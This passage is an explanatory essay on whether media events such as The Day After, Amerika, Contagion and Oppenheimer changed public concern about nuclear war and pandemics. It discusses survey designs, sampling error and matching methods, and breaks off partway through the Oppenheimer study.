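# Do Major Media Events Change Public Concern About Catastrophic Technologies?

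## Media events, public concern and how a change is measured

A media event is a film, broadcast, accident, product release or public statement that most people encounter through heavy media coverage within a short time. Journalists and campaigners often credit such events with raising public concern about nuclear weapons, nuclear power, pandemics or artificial intelligence (AI). Testing this claim requires opinion data from before and after the event, and a way to estimate what people would have thought without it.

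Researchers have concentrated on a few cases. On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States, to roughly 100 million viewers. That audience made it the most-watched television film in history, according to *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012). On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine, and within days news of the fallout had reached people across Europe and beyond. *Contagion*, a Hollywood film about a lethal new virus, opened in September 2011 and gained a new audience at home when COVID-19 spread in early 2020. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and had a million users within five days. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.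 Hundreds of researchers and executives had signed it, and most people who heard of it did so through the news.

Viewers of *The Day After* watched a two-hour drama, whereas hardly anyone witnessed the Chernobyl explosion. Indirect exposure means learning about an event through news and conversation, without seeing the film or using the product. It complicates every comparison between an audience and everyone else.

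### Four outcomes

"Concern" covers at least four things. Salience is how much people think and talk about an issue, or how highly they rank it against other issues. Pollsters often measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Perceived risk is how likely or how bad people judge a harm to be. A policy preference is a view about what government should do, such as freezing nuclear arsenals or closing reactors. Action is what people do about an issue, such as joining a group, giving money or writing to a legislator.

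Any of these can change while the others stay the same. After seeing a film, someone who has long thought nuclear war likely may start thinking about it every day without changing their estimate of the risk. Two viewers may be equally frightened, but one may want fewer missiles and the other more, as a deterrent. A rise in worry is therefore weak evidence of support for a treaty, and such support is weak evidence that someone will march for one.

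### Why an event might move opinion

Agenda-setting is the idea that the amount of coverage a problem receives affects how important the audience thinks it is, whether or not the coverage changes anyone's views on the substance. The early evidence was a correlation between the problems that voters' news media covered most and the problems those voters named as most important. That leaves open whether editors were leading the public or following it.

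Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, avoided this difficulty by editing the news. Residents of New Haven, Connecticut, came to a university office on several consecutive days to watch what they believed was the previous evening's newscast. The researchers had added stories about a chosen problem. In the first experiment, 13 people saw stories about weaknesses in American defence and 15 did not. Defence rose from sixth to second in a list of eight national problems among the 13, and its rank did not change in the control group. A second experiment produced similar shifts for defence and pollution but none for inflation, which participants had already scored at 18.5 out of 20. When people already rate a danger near the top of the scale, a media event can do little to raise their score.

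The groups were tiny, and the measure of importance combined how important people thought the problem was, how much they cared, how often they talked about it, and whether they wanted the government to do more even if that meant higher taxes. The last is a policy preference, so the experiment is slightly weaker evidence about salience alone than its reputation suggests.

A different account tries to explain why some accidents with few casualties have enormous consequences. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, proposed that information about a hazard passes through "amplification stations", among them scientists, news organisations, activist groups and circles of friends. Each selects and interprets what it receives, then passes on a stronger or weaker version. People respond to that version, and their response affects regulation, business and other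 technologies. Their leading example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radiation released, yet the accident brought stricter rules, greater opposition to nuclear power and reduced operation of reactors worldwide. The same process can also mute a risk, as they argued it had for indoor radon and smoking. They called this a framework and not yet a theory. That caution is fair, because the framework fits a large public reaction and a small one equally well, so it is better at describing what happened after an accident than at predicting it.

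Films may work differently from other messages. Theories of narrative persuasion hold that people absorbed in a story argue back less than they would against a speech, and that entertainment attracts viewers who would avoid an overt appeal. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled randomised experiments with films, television and radio drama. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, the stories shifted audiences by an average of 0.24 standard deviations in the intended direction. That would be about 12 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. In field experiments the average was only 0.11 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Stories did not reliably beat non-narrative messages with the same content, which suggests that much of a film's advantage comes from the size of its audience. Only four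 of the 63 experimental comparisons behind the main estimates measured salience, the priority people gave an issue, which is too few to say whether fiction raises it.

Policy preferences are probably the hardest to change. Page, Shapiro and Dempsey (1987) argued in *What Moves Public Opinion?* that new information changes them only if people receive it, understand it, find it relevant and credible, and did not already believe it. Even a vivid, widely watched film can fail to meet the last condition, since people in 1983 already believed that nuclear war would be terrible.

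### Why the change might fade

Decay is the fading of an opinion change after the event. The classic explanation comes from the economist Anthony Downs. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" in five stages:

1. A problem exists and alarms some specialists, but the public pays little attention.
2. Dramatic events bring sudden alarm, together with optimism that society can fix the problem quickly.
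3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines, because some people lose heart, others find the subject too threatening to think about and others get bored, while a newer issue takes its place.
5. The issue settles into a long period of low attention with occasional revivals.

Downs thought that attention in the last stage usually stays above its original level, partly because agencies and programmes founded during the alarm continue after it fades. An accident can therefore still affect government after polls have returned to normal. This is one reason political scientists study "focusing events", sudden and harmful events that push a problem onto the policy agenda.

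Downs offered no statistical test. Peters and Hogwood (*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, 1985) looked for the pattern in 2,071 foundings, replacements and closures of American federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade, and in five areas, including defence and welfare, activity averaged 66 per cent more after the peak than before it. This supports the claim about lasting institutions but is only indirect evidence of what the public was thinking.

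Opinion polls show some fading too. Pollsters tend to start asking about a policy when it is already in the news, and Page and colleagues found that support was about 2.7 points lower, on average, when pollsters repeated the question some months later. In experiments with fiction, Rahmani and colleagues found sizeable effects even when researchers waited before measuring, but the effects declined in nearly every study that measured both early and late. A single poll taken the week after a broadcast will usually measure opinion near its peak.

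### Comparing before with after

The effect of an event on one person is the difference between the answer they give afterwards and the answer they would have given at the same moment if the event had not happened. Nobody can observe the second answer, so every survey design is a way of estimating it.

The commonest design is the repeated cross-section, in which pollsters put the same question to a new sample each time. The estimate is a subtraction:

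before-after difference = share after − share before

Chance alone will make two samples differ. If p is the share giving an answer in each poll and n the number of people interviewed, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With 1,000 people in each poll and opinion near 50 per cent, this comes to √(0.00025 + 0.00025), or about 2.24 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96, the usual standard for 95 per cent confidence, gives 4.4 points. Any smaller difference between the two polls could easily be sampling noise. A true change of exactly 4.4 points would be statistically significant only about half the time, and a change has to be about 6.3 points to be detected four times out of five. Page and colleagues found an average change of roughly 5 points across 80 pairs of identically worded policy questions, asked about three months apart. Two ordinary polls will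 therefore miss many shifts of typical size, and a finding of "no significant change" often means that the samples were too small to show whether opinion had changed.

A difference that passes this test may still have a cause other than the event. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, divided the possible error in a before-after comparison into four parts that add together. First, different kinds of people may have answered the two polls. Second, other things may have happened in between, such as a summit or a second accident. Third, people may have reacted to the event before it took place, which would usually make the measured change too small. This is a real possibility with a film that a network has advertised for weeks. Fourth, respondents may have become more or less candid. Changes in question wording can also mislead. Being "worried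 about nuclear war" is different from thinking "nuclear war likely", so a difference between answers to the two questions is not evidence of a trend. Page and colleagues therefore used only questions that a polling organisation had repeated word for word.

A panel survey interviews the same people more than once, which avoids the problem of comparing different people and is also more precise. If individuals' answers in the two rounds correlate at 0.6, the 4.4-point threshold for 1,000 people falls to about 2.8 points. But the first interview may affect the second. Respondents may repeat their earlier answers to be consistent, which hides real change, or a questionnaire about nuclear war may prompt them to think about a subject they had ignored. Bertoli and colleagues point out that spacing the interviews further apart weakens this influence but allows more time for unrelated events.

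Occasionally an event interrupts a survey already under way, and researchers compare people interviewed just before it with people interviewed just after. According to *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2020), this works only if the date of each interview is as good as random and nothing else that could affect the answers changes at the same time. In 18 of 21 countries in the 2014 European Social Survey, people who needed more contact attempts were interviewed significantly later, so an accident halfway through would have left more of the hard-to-reach in the "after" group. Splitting the sample also leaves two smaller ones. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* (Frese, 2026) reports more than 45 million placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, on survey data from 40 countries. Standard methods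 produced false positives at more than double the intended 5 per cent rate, so a single result of this kind that only just reaches significance deserves little weight.

### Comparing viewers with non-viewers

Comparing people who saw a film with people who did not seems more direct, but it is subject to selective exposure, the tendency of people who already differ in their views to choose different films and news. Someone already anxious about nuclear war may be more likely to watch a film about it, or more likely to avoid it. A matched comparison pairs viewers with non-viewers who resemble them in age, education, politics and other recorded traits, but it cannot correct for traits that nobody measured. Muñoz and colleagues warn against matching on anything the event may have altered. Pairing people by how worried they were after the film, for example, would remove the effect being studied.

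Where there are interviews from both before and after, difference-in-differences takes the change among viewers and subtracts the change among non-viewers over the same period:

(viewers after − viewers before) − (non-viewers after − non-viewers before)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the share of people who call nuclear war a serious danger rises from 40 to 48 per cent among a film's viewers and from 40 to 45 per cent among non-viewers. The film's estimated effect is (48 − 40) − (45 − 40) = 3 percentage points. Comparing the changes removes any fixed difference between the groups. The estimate is correct if the share among viewers would also have risen by 5 points without the film.

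The meaning of the 3-point difference depends on what caused the 5-point rise that both groups shared. If a diplomatic crisis caused all of it, the film moved viewers by 3 points and non-viewers not at all. If non-viewers moved because they had read about the film and argued over it at work, the film's effect was 8 points among viewers and 5 among the rest, and the 3-point difference leaves out most of that effect. Suppose 40 per cent of the public watched. National opinion then rose by 6.2 points, of which the film accounts for 1.2 if the crisis caused the shared rise and all 6.2 if the film did. The four percentages are the same in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as what else was in the news that week, can help decide between the two explanations.

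Page and colleagues rejected comparisons between media audiences and everyone else because they thought nearly everybody encounters the content, directly or second-hand. Bertoli and colleagues likewise count everyone who lived through an event as exposed to it. That definition suits a question about the whole public, but it means relying again on a before-after comparison, with the risk that some other event caused the change.

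A randomised experiment deals with selective exposure by randomly assigning people to watch or not. Both groups see the same news that week, so outside events affect them equally, and any difference larger than chance would produce must come from the film or message. The result applies to people whom a researcher has asked to watch, often alone and with a questionnaire to fill in afterwards. But when a film is broadcast nationally, people choose whether to watch, and the next day they hear about it from their neighbours and from politicians on the news.

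## Surveys before and after The Day After

*The Day After* follows residents of Lawrence, Kansas, and nearby Kansas City through the days before a nuclear war, the attack and the radiation sickness that follows. The film does not reveal which superpower fired first, and none of its characters takes a position on nuclear weapons. When ABC broadcast it on a Sunday evening, 46 per cent of American households with a television tuned in, or 62 per cent of those with a set switched on. A live discussion programme, *Viewpoint*, followed immediately. On it, Secretary of State George Shultz defended nuclear deterrence, and the astronomer Carl Sagan explained why a real war would be worse than the one in the film. Many viewers therefore saw both the film and the government's reply, and later surveys measured the effect of the two together.

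Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, which would have stopped both superpowers from testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, expected the film to bring them recruits. Overpeck describes the viewing parties, vigils and telephone lines they organised around it. Members of one group, Physicians for Social Responsibility, appeared on more than 150 television programmes and 100 radio programmes around the day of the broadcast. Some activists feared that the film would leave people too despondent to act.

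Opponents of the freeze also expected the film to have a large effect. Kevin Hopkins, director of the White House Office of Policy Information, saw it on 2 November and wrote to the presidential adviser Edwin Meese the next day. In his memorandum, *The Day After* (Hopkins, 1983), he warned that the film "could have a significant effect on public opinion" and proposed that President Reagan speak on television for five minutes just before the broadcast. An attached draft article argued that freeze campaigners hoped to terrify the public into demanding an immediate halt to the American weapons programme, and that they might partly succeed. William Rusher, publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria".

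### Thinking about nuclear war

Researchers ran dozens of studies of the broadcast. Three years later, the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed them in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) and concluded that the film's main effect was to make nuclear war more salient. In five studies, people said they spent more time thinking about nuclear war afterwards. The increase faded within several weeks.

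One of the five was a panel survey that the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman published in 1985. By Fiske's account, their respondents thought more about nuclear war if they had read newspaper articles about the film or discussed it with other people, and attention rose most among less-educated viewers. Respondents also became more pessimistic about food supplies, medical care and the chance of rebuilding the country after an attack. The film had shown these things in detail, so respondents seem to have drawn information from it. Their views on nuclear policy did not change.

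For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same respondents again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient, and many of the changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not watched. The researchers concluded that the publicity and controversy around the film had contributed to its impact. This is plausible and agrees with Feldman and Sigelman's result on newspapers and conversation. But because the people who had not watched changed too, they cannot serve as an unaffected comparison group. American Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany that month, and arms talks between the superpowers had reached a stalemate. Either could have made people think more about nuclear war.

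Schofield and Pavelchak also found a fall in political efficacy, the belief that one's own political actions can make a difference. After the broadcast, people rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower and had less wish to survive one, and their emotional reactions became more passive. Yet people, especially viewers, were more likely to say they intended to do something against nuclear war. The two results are compatible if people felt they ought to act but doubted it would help. Stating an intention to an interviewer also takes little effort, so it is weak evidence that someone will act.

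Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, measured salience in two ways and found a more mixed result. They telephoned 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the broadcast and 232 after it, and asked about their concerns and their intention to watch. Viewing made people more likely to name a nuclear issue as a main concern, but it did not affect how important they rated nuclear war compared with inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad. A film can apparently bring a subject to mind without making people rate it higher when an interviewer reads out a list of issues. Viewers also discussed nuclear issues more, but Miller and Quarles attributed this to selective exposure, meaning that people who already talked about the subject were more likely to watch. With samples this small, a percentage near 50 has to change by about 12 points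 for the difference to be statistically significant, so finding no effect on the ratings is weak evidence that there was none.

### Fear and how quickly it passed

The film frightened viewers, at least briefly. In *War of the Worlds Revisited*, Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987) gave 37 viewers a standard questionnaire about how anxious they felt at that moment, immediately before and after they watched. The average score rose from 40.9 to 54.7 on a scale from 20 to 80. Nineteen of them filled it in again 72 hours later. Their average was 43.8 before the film, 55.5 just after it and 42.2 at the follow-up.

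Nearly half the group had dropped out by then, and the viewers were unusual to begin with, since 13 of the 37 had been active in groups that raised awareness of nuclear war. The study also had no control group. Daniel and colleagues cited earlier research in which male students took the same questionnaire after a film about accidents in a woodworking shop. The students' anxiety rose by 14 points, compared with 11 among the men who watched *The Day After*. A large immediate reaction on this scale may therefore be weak evidence of fear of nuclear war in particular.

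Other researchers found milder or longer-lasting reactions. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986) reports a telephone survey, conducted the night after the broadcast, of a random sample of parents with children aged 3 to 18. Older children had been more upset than younger ones, but the parents' answers suggested that the film had not been very upsetting overall. Fiske, by contrast, cites a study in which the emotional impact on adults lasted at least a couple of weeks. The difference may partly reflect what researchers count as an emotion. Answers about how tense someone feels right now will return to normal sooner than answers about whether nuclear war worries them.

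The effect of the advance warnings is also unclear. ABC, the American Psychiatric Association and several other organizations had told the public to expect a distressing film. Daniel and colleagues thought the warnings had let viewers prepare themselves. But Fiske describes an experiment in which expecting to be upset probably made the film more upsetting.

### Policy preferences and the president

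In the largest before-and-after comparison, *Before and After "The Day After"*, Adams and colleagues (1984) telephoned 510 people across the United States on the evening of 20 November before the programme, and 418 later that evening after it. They asked about defence spending, a mutual nuclear freeze, unilateral disarmament, the likelihood and severity of nuclear war, and whether respondents felt able to influence war and peace. The answers did not change significantly, even after adjusting for age, education, sex and party.

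Interviewing people on the same night almost rules out other news as a cause of any change, but it also leaves them no time to discuss the film or read the next day's papers. Because the samples were modest, a true shift had to be about 9 points for the poll to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The poll is therefore good evidence against a large shift in opinion, but it would usually have missed a change of ordinary size.

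One answer did change, in a direction neither side had predicted. Adams and colleagues asked whether nuclear war was more likely under Reagan or under Walter Mondale, a Democratic candidate for president. Nearly 47 per cent declined to name either man before the broadcast and 58 per cent after it, and the change favoured Reagan. The journal account of the research, *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, the term for the support a president often gains during an international crisis. An 11-point difference is well beyond sampling error. The rally was limited, though, because people became less willing to blame Reagan for a future war, which is different from approving of his policies. Shultz's appearance may have helped, if enough respondents saw it before they were interviewed. Overpeck mentions a poll reported in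 *Time* with a similar result. After watching, more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies and fewer thought war likely.

None of the 14 papers Fiske cites found that the broadcast changed policy preferences, which is stronger evidence than any single poll could provide. The papers used national, local and classroom samples, with measurements taken from minutes to months after the broadcast. Many of the samples were small, so the studies could all have missed a shift of a few points, but both camps had predicted a much larger one.

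There are two good explanations for the lack of movement. The first is that about 77 per cent of Americans already favoured a mutual freeze, which left few people to convert. The second comes from *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"* (Nelson and Slem, 1984), in which 370 students answered an 18-item questionnaire eight days before the broadcast and ten days after it, without being told its purpose. Their attitudes to arms control were correlated with their beliefs about Soviet intentions and about whether the United States needed nuclear superiority, and the film dealt with neither subject. It made viewers more convinced that nuclear war would be terrible, but supporters and opponents of the freeze already agreed about that.

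Researchers also found little evidence that the film led viewers to act. Crossen and colleagues examined communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement against nuclear weapons. Overpeck reports that White House operators needed a day to count their calls, and that ABC received 1,000, mostly favourable, or one for every 100,000 of the film's 100 million viewers. Hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls. According to Fiske, people also rang an antinuclear telephone number and contacted Physicians for Social Responsibility, mainly to ask for information rather than to volunteer. These enquiries are some evidence of interest, which fits the rise in salience.

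### When non-viewers change too

Several of these studies compared viewers with non-viewers, and the results conflict. Nelson and Slem found that only viewers became significantly more anxious about nuclear war, while Schofield and Pavelchak found that many reactions changed in both groups. The two findings may be closer than they look, because a change that is significant only among viewers does not show that the groups differed. The non-viewers may have changed almost as much, or there may have been too few of them to detect a change.

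A small study of students is harder to reconcile with the other surveys. Steyaert and colleagues (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, expected the film to weaken people's intention to prevent nuclear war because it would frighten them without offering a way to reduce the danger. They tested 63 undergraduates before and after the broadcast and gave questionnaires to 316 students who had not seen it. Viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons, while non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. The researchers suggested that the surrounding programmes and discussion had made non-viewers think about the subject too, but without the images that made viewers' thoughts so negative.

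If that is right, non-viewers were not an untouched comparison group. Suppose that, on a hypothetical scale of approval of nuclear weapons, viewers fall by 2 points and non-viewers rise by 3. The difference-in-differences estimate is (−2) − 3 = −5. If publicity raised everyone's approval by 3 points, −5 is the correct effect of watching, although the film and its publicity together moved viewers by only −2. If publicity instead irritated only the sort of people who had decided not to watch, viewers' approval would not have risen without the film. Its effect on them was then −2, and the estimate is more than double that. A researcher who compared the groups only after the broadcast would see a 5-point gap if they had started level, and would probably attribute all of it to a change among viewers, although non-viewers accounted for 3 of the 5 points.

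The result needs replication. Steyaert and colleagues acknowledged that most other studies of the broadcast had not found the same pattern, and a shift among students during a national controversy could have many causes.

### The longer record of nuclear fear

Surveys that began in November 1983 polled a public that was already frightened. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) gathered 44 questions that American pollsters asked between 1980 and 1991 about whether nuclear war was likely or inevitable. The average share of respondents who thought so peaked at about 40 per cent in 1982, the year before the film. It was about 39 per cent in 1983 and fell to 22.5 per cent by 1991.

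These yearly averages are rough because they combine questions about "the next few years" with others about the next decade and others that set no date. The lowest average, for 1986, comes from two questions in a single poll, one of which concerned war with China. The difference between 1982 and 1983 is too small to be meaningful. Still, the averages show that expectations of nuclear war were high well before the broadcast and did not rise sharply in the year of the film.

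One question avoids the problem of wording. The polling firm Yankelovich, Skelly and White repeatedly asked Americans, for *Time*, how much the possibility of nuclear war worried them personally. Powell gives these figures for 1983:

| Poll ended | Worried "a lot" |
|---|---|
| 27 June | 51% |
| 22 September | 59% |
| 8 December | 60% |

The rise came between June and September, and much of it was probably due to a Soviet fighter shooting down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing everyone on board. Between September and December, Americans saw *The Day After* and read Sagan's warning, in a newspaper supplement on 30 October, that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could block out the sun. Worry rose by one point in that period, far less than the sampling error of an ordinary poll. Anxiety about the airliner may have faded just as anxiety about the film replaced it, but the three polls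 cannot confirm this.

Priorities changed more. In a poll completed on 8 December, 18 per cent named nuclear war or a related matter as the country's most important concern, twice the 1983 average of 9 per cent in Powell's collection. Economic problems still drew 52 per cent. The doubling is approximate because pollsters did not all offer the same options, but it is consistent with the studies that found that salience increased while perceived risk changed little.

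The wish to survive a nuclear war also declined over the longer term. In *Los Angeles Times* polls, 53 per cent of Americans said in March 1982 that they would not want to live through an all-out nuclear war, and 63 per cent said so in November 1985. Each poll had more than 1,500 respondents, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Schofield and Pavelchak found a change in the same direction after the broadcast. But the two polls were more than three and a half years apart, so the film's share of the increase is unknown.

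### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different outcomes. Studies that asked how often people thought about nuclear war tended to find an increase, and studies that asked what the government should do found none. Schofield and Pavelchak pointed out that the polls that gave the impression the film had failed had concentrated on government policy.

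Studies disagree about whether the film changed people's sense of political efficacy or how likely they thought nuclear war was. Fiske concluded that it had essentially no effect on either, while Schofield and Pavelchak reported effects on both. Timing may explain the difference. Adams and colleagues, who found no change in either, measured them within hours of the film, whereas Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents had lived through two weeks of argument before it and more afterward. Little in that argument would have made an ordinary person feel powerful. On *Viewpoint*, the presenter, Ted Koppel, asked Shultz what citizens could do, and Shultz replied that they could support the president's policies. Such exchanges may have contributed as much as the film itself to a sense of helplessness.

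The date of the baseline also matters because publicity began weeks before the broadcast. Activists had been passing round unauthorised copies, and magazines had run long articles about the film. A survey that began on the 20th would have missed any change this publicity had already caused. Schofield and Pavelchak, who had the earliest baseline of the surveys described here, found the widest range of effects. Nelson and Slem, who started eight days before the broadcast, found more anxiety among viewers, and Adams and colleagues, who started on the evening of the broadcast, found almost nothing. One would expect this order if publicity had already caused some of the change, but the studies also differed in whom they asked and what they asked, so the pattern is only suggestive.

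Publicity before the broadcast may have hidden an increase in salience from the later surveys. It is less likely to have hidden a large increase in fear, because the September poll on worry was taken before most of the publicity, and worry had still not risen by December.

Few researchers followed respondents for long. The anxiety scores cover three days, and Nelson and Slem's second questionnaire came ten days after the film. The evidence on salience covers several weeks, by which time the effect was fading. Some of the studies in Fiske's review measured policy preferences months later, but they had found no initial change, so they cannot show how long one would last. Six months after the broadcast, the *New York Times* reported on a group of high-school students. One said the film would influence their first vote, and another called it a "flop" that friends had soon stopped discussing.

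### A second test: Amerika

In February 1987 ABC broadcast *Amerika*, a drama with the opposite political slant to *The Day After*. It ran for fourteen and a half hours over a single week and depicted the United States ten years after a bloodless Soviet takeover, with occupying troops under a United Nations flag. Its audience was smaller than that of *The Day After*. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Back in the USSA*, it fell from 38 per cent of television viewers on the first night to 28 per cent on the fourth.

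William Adams, who had led the 1983 telephone polls, measured opinion again before and after the series. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC, 1987), a Washington think tank, reported his figures from a newspaper column. Before the series, 49 per cent of the sample thought the United Nations was doing a good job; afterwards, 50 per cent of the viewers he reinterviewed thought so. The share who considered military spending too high went from 45 to 42 per cent, and the share who believed Americans took their freedoms for granted went from 80 to 78 per cent. If the first figure in each pair covers the whole sample and the second only viewers, selective exposure could have hidden a modest change. Even so, viewers' opinions were about the same after the series, which was far longer than *The Day After* and presented the opposing view.

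This supports the view that direct exposure to a television drama seldom changes policy preferences. The figures include no separate group of non-viewers, so they cannot show how much indirect exposure matters. Campaigners had protested against *Amerika*, and the UN Secretary-General had objected to its portrayal of the organisation, so people who never watched an episode had reason to argue about it. According to EPPC's account, Adams also asked about institutions, spending and national character, but not about how often people had thought about the Soviet Union that week. The studies of *The Day After* had found the clearest change on that kind of question.

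## Comparing people who did and did not see a film

*The Day After* reached almost its whole audience on one evening, but people see most films over months or years. No single date separates "before" from "after" for these films, so researchers usually compare viewers with non-viewers. The main difficulty is selective exposure, because people who choose to see a film may already be more concerned about its subject than people who don't.

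### How matching works

To match viewers with similar non-viewers, researchers commonly use a propensity score, which is a person's estimated probability of seeing the film, given what the survey recorded about them. The procedure is as follows:

1. Ask people whether they saw the film, and record characteristics that might have influenced the choice, such as age, education and taste in films.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts viewing from those characteristics, and use it to give each person a score between 0 and 1.
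3. Pair each viewer with a non-viewer who has a similar score, and drop anyone without a close partner.
4. Check that the two groups now have similar characteristics, then compare their answers.

The estimate is an average over the pairs:

effect on viewers = average of (viewer's answer − matched non-viewer's answer)

Matching on a single score is a practical compromise. Eight yes-or-no characteristics produce 2⁸ = 256 combinations, so in a survey of a few hundred people, many viewers would have no exact match among non-viewers. Two people with the same score may have little in common, but across many pairs, viewers and non-viewers should have about the same mix of recorded characteristics.

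Matching on a propensity score has the same limits as other kinds of matching. Unmeasured traits can still bias the result, and so can matching on anything the film may have changed. The method also requires that every kind of viewer have a comparable non-viewer, and that neither the film nor its publicity affected the non-viewers. A larger sample makes comparable non-viewers easier to find, but it does not solve the other problems.

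### Contagion

Participant Media, a production company that aims to change society through its films, co-financed *Contagion* and later paid the Norman Lear Center at the University of Southern California to study the film's effects. The resulting study, Blakley and Shin's *Going Viral*, surveyed 1,007 people online between April and September 2014, more than two years after the film's release. The Lear Center designed and ran the study independently but recruited respondents through Participant's newsletter, websites and social media accounts.

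This produced an unusual sample. Of the 342 respondents who had seen *Contagion*, 76 per cent were women, 5 per cent were Republicans and all but two had seen another Participant film. The 329 non-viewers came through the same channels, which made the two groups more alike and improved the comparison. But the results provide little evidence about an ordinary cinema audience.

Blakley and Shin considered 30 variables and built their score from eight that predicted viewing. One was being female. Three concerned exposure to the subject: having heard about pandemics in the news, having heard about them in conversation, and having seen *How a Virus Changes the World*, apparently one of the campaign's online videos. Three concerned people's reasons for watching or recommending films about social issues. The remaining one was worry about a viral pandemic. Matching left 163 viewers and 163 non-viewers,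 who compared as follows:

| Outcome | Viewers compared with matched non-viewers |
|---|---|
| Knowing that viruses mutate; score on a quiz about pandemics | Higher |
| Familiarity with, and attitude to, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | No difference |
| Importance of equal access to vaccines | No difference |
| Importance of funding quarantine centres and vaccine research | Lower |
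| Preparing an emergency kit; talking to others about viruses; washing hands carefully | More likely |
| Covering coughs; staying at home when ill; not touching the face | No difference |
| Getting a flu vaccination | No difference |

Viewers and non-viewers differed on about half of the 14 outcomes, whereas chance would usually produce about one difference. The gains in knowledge are the most believable, since the film explains how viruses spread and change. Blakley and Shin report the direction of the differences but not their size. With 163 people in each group, percentages near 50 have to differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant, so a finding of "no difference" doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

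The share of the sample getting a first flu vaccination rose from 7 per cent in 2011, the year of the film, to 31 per cent in 2013. Researchers who studied only viewers might have credited *Contagion* with the increase, but non-viewers had changed just as much. The comparison also casts doubt on viewers' own accounts of how the film affected them. Forty per cent thought it had made them more careful about washing their hands, covering coughs, staying at home when ill and not touching their faces, but only hand-washing was more common among viewers than among matched non-viewers.

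The study has a more serious flaw, which is that it could not detect an effect on worry. Respondents reported their worry about a pandemic after viewers had seen the film, and Blakley and Shin then used those answers to match them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a survey has 200 viewers and 200 non-viewers, and that 80 people in each group would have been worried without the film. The film frightens another 40 viewers:

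| | Worried | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 120 | 80 |
| Non-viewers | 80 | 120 |

The true effect is 20 percentage points, since 60 per cent of viewers are worried and only 40 per cent would have been without seeing the film. If viewers are matched to non-viewers on worry, 80 worried viewers pair with 80 worried non-viewers, and 80 calm viewers with 80 calm non-viewers. The other 40 worried viewers have no match and are dropped. Half of the matched viewers and half of the matched non-viewers are worried, so the estimated effect is zero.

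Worried people were more likely to have seen *Contagion*. Blakley and Shin treated the worry as a reason people chose the film, but it could equally be a result of watching it. Their survey has no answers from before the film, so it cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

The same problem may have distorted other results. Viewers whom the film had made anxious would often have been matched with non-viewers who had worried about disease for years and probably cared more about vaccine research anyway. This could explain the odd finding that viewers thought such research less important. Blakley and Shin point out that average ratings were already close to 9 out of 10, and they suspected that news of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa had also affected the ratings. But both groups lived through the outbreak, so it would explain a gap only if it had affected non-viewers more, or if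 more non-viewers had replied after it began.

Ebola became a leading news story in the United States in late July, partway through the survey. On 10 August the researchers added two questions about it, which 18 per cent of the sample, or about 180 people, answered. Forty-five per cent said the outbreak had made them more afraid of a global pandemic, but only 6 per cent, about 11 people, had done anything to protect themselves. The 45 per cent figure relies on respondents' own judgement of what had changed their feelings. Very few Americans were at risk from Ebola, so inaction may have been sensible.

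Blakley and Shin acknowledge that matching is correlational and does not permit causal conclusions, and that this was the smallest sample they had used it on. Elsewhere they use causal wording that the design does not support, such as "the film increased knowledge about viruses".

### Oppenheimer

*Oppenheimer*, Christopher Nolan's 2023 film about the physicist who led the development of the first atomic bomb, had earned almost $1 billion by March 2024. Campaigners for disarmament and arms control hoped it would revive public interest in their causes. Political scientists tested this in Italy, which hosts American nuclear weapons, and published their results in 2026.

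Unlike the Lear Center's study, this one included a survey from before the film's release. The polling firm Ipsos questioned 1,003 Italians aged 18 to 64 in April 2023 and a new sample of 1,095 in September. Of the September sample, 214 had seen the film, 674 had not but planned to, and 207 did not intend to. Selective exposure was obvious, as viewers were 38 years old on average and those who did not intend to go were 47. Fifty-one per cent of viewers were highly educated, compared with 27 per cent of those who did not intend to go. Viewers were also more often men.

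The surveys used seven-point scales to measure agreement with four kinds of policy: unconditionally withdrawing the American weapons from Italy, negotiating arms control, adding to the nuclear weapons in Italy or building Italian ones, and using nuclear weapons in war. They did not measure how much people thought about nuclear war, the outcome that had changed most clearly after *The Day After*.

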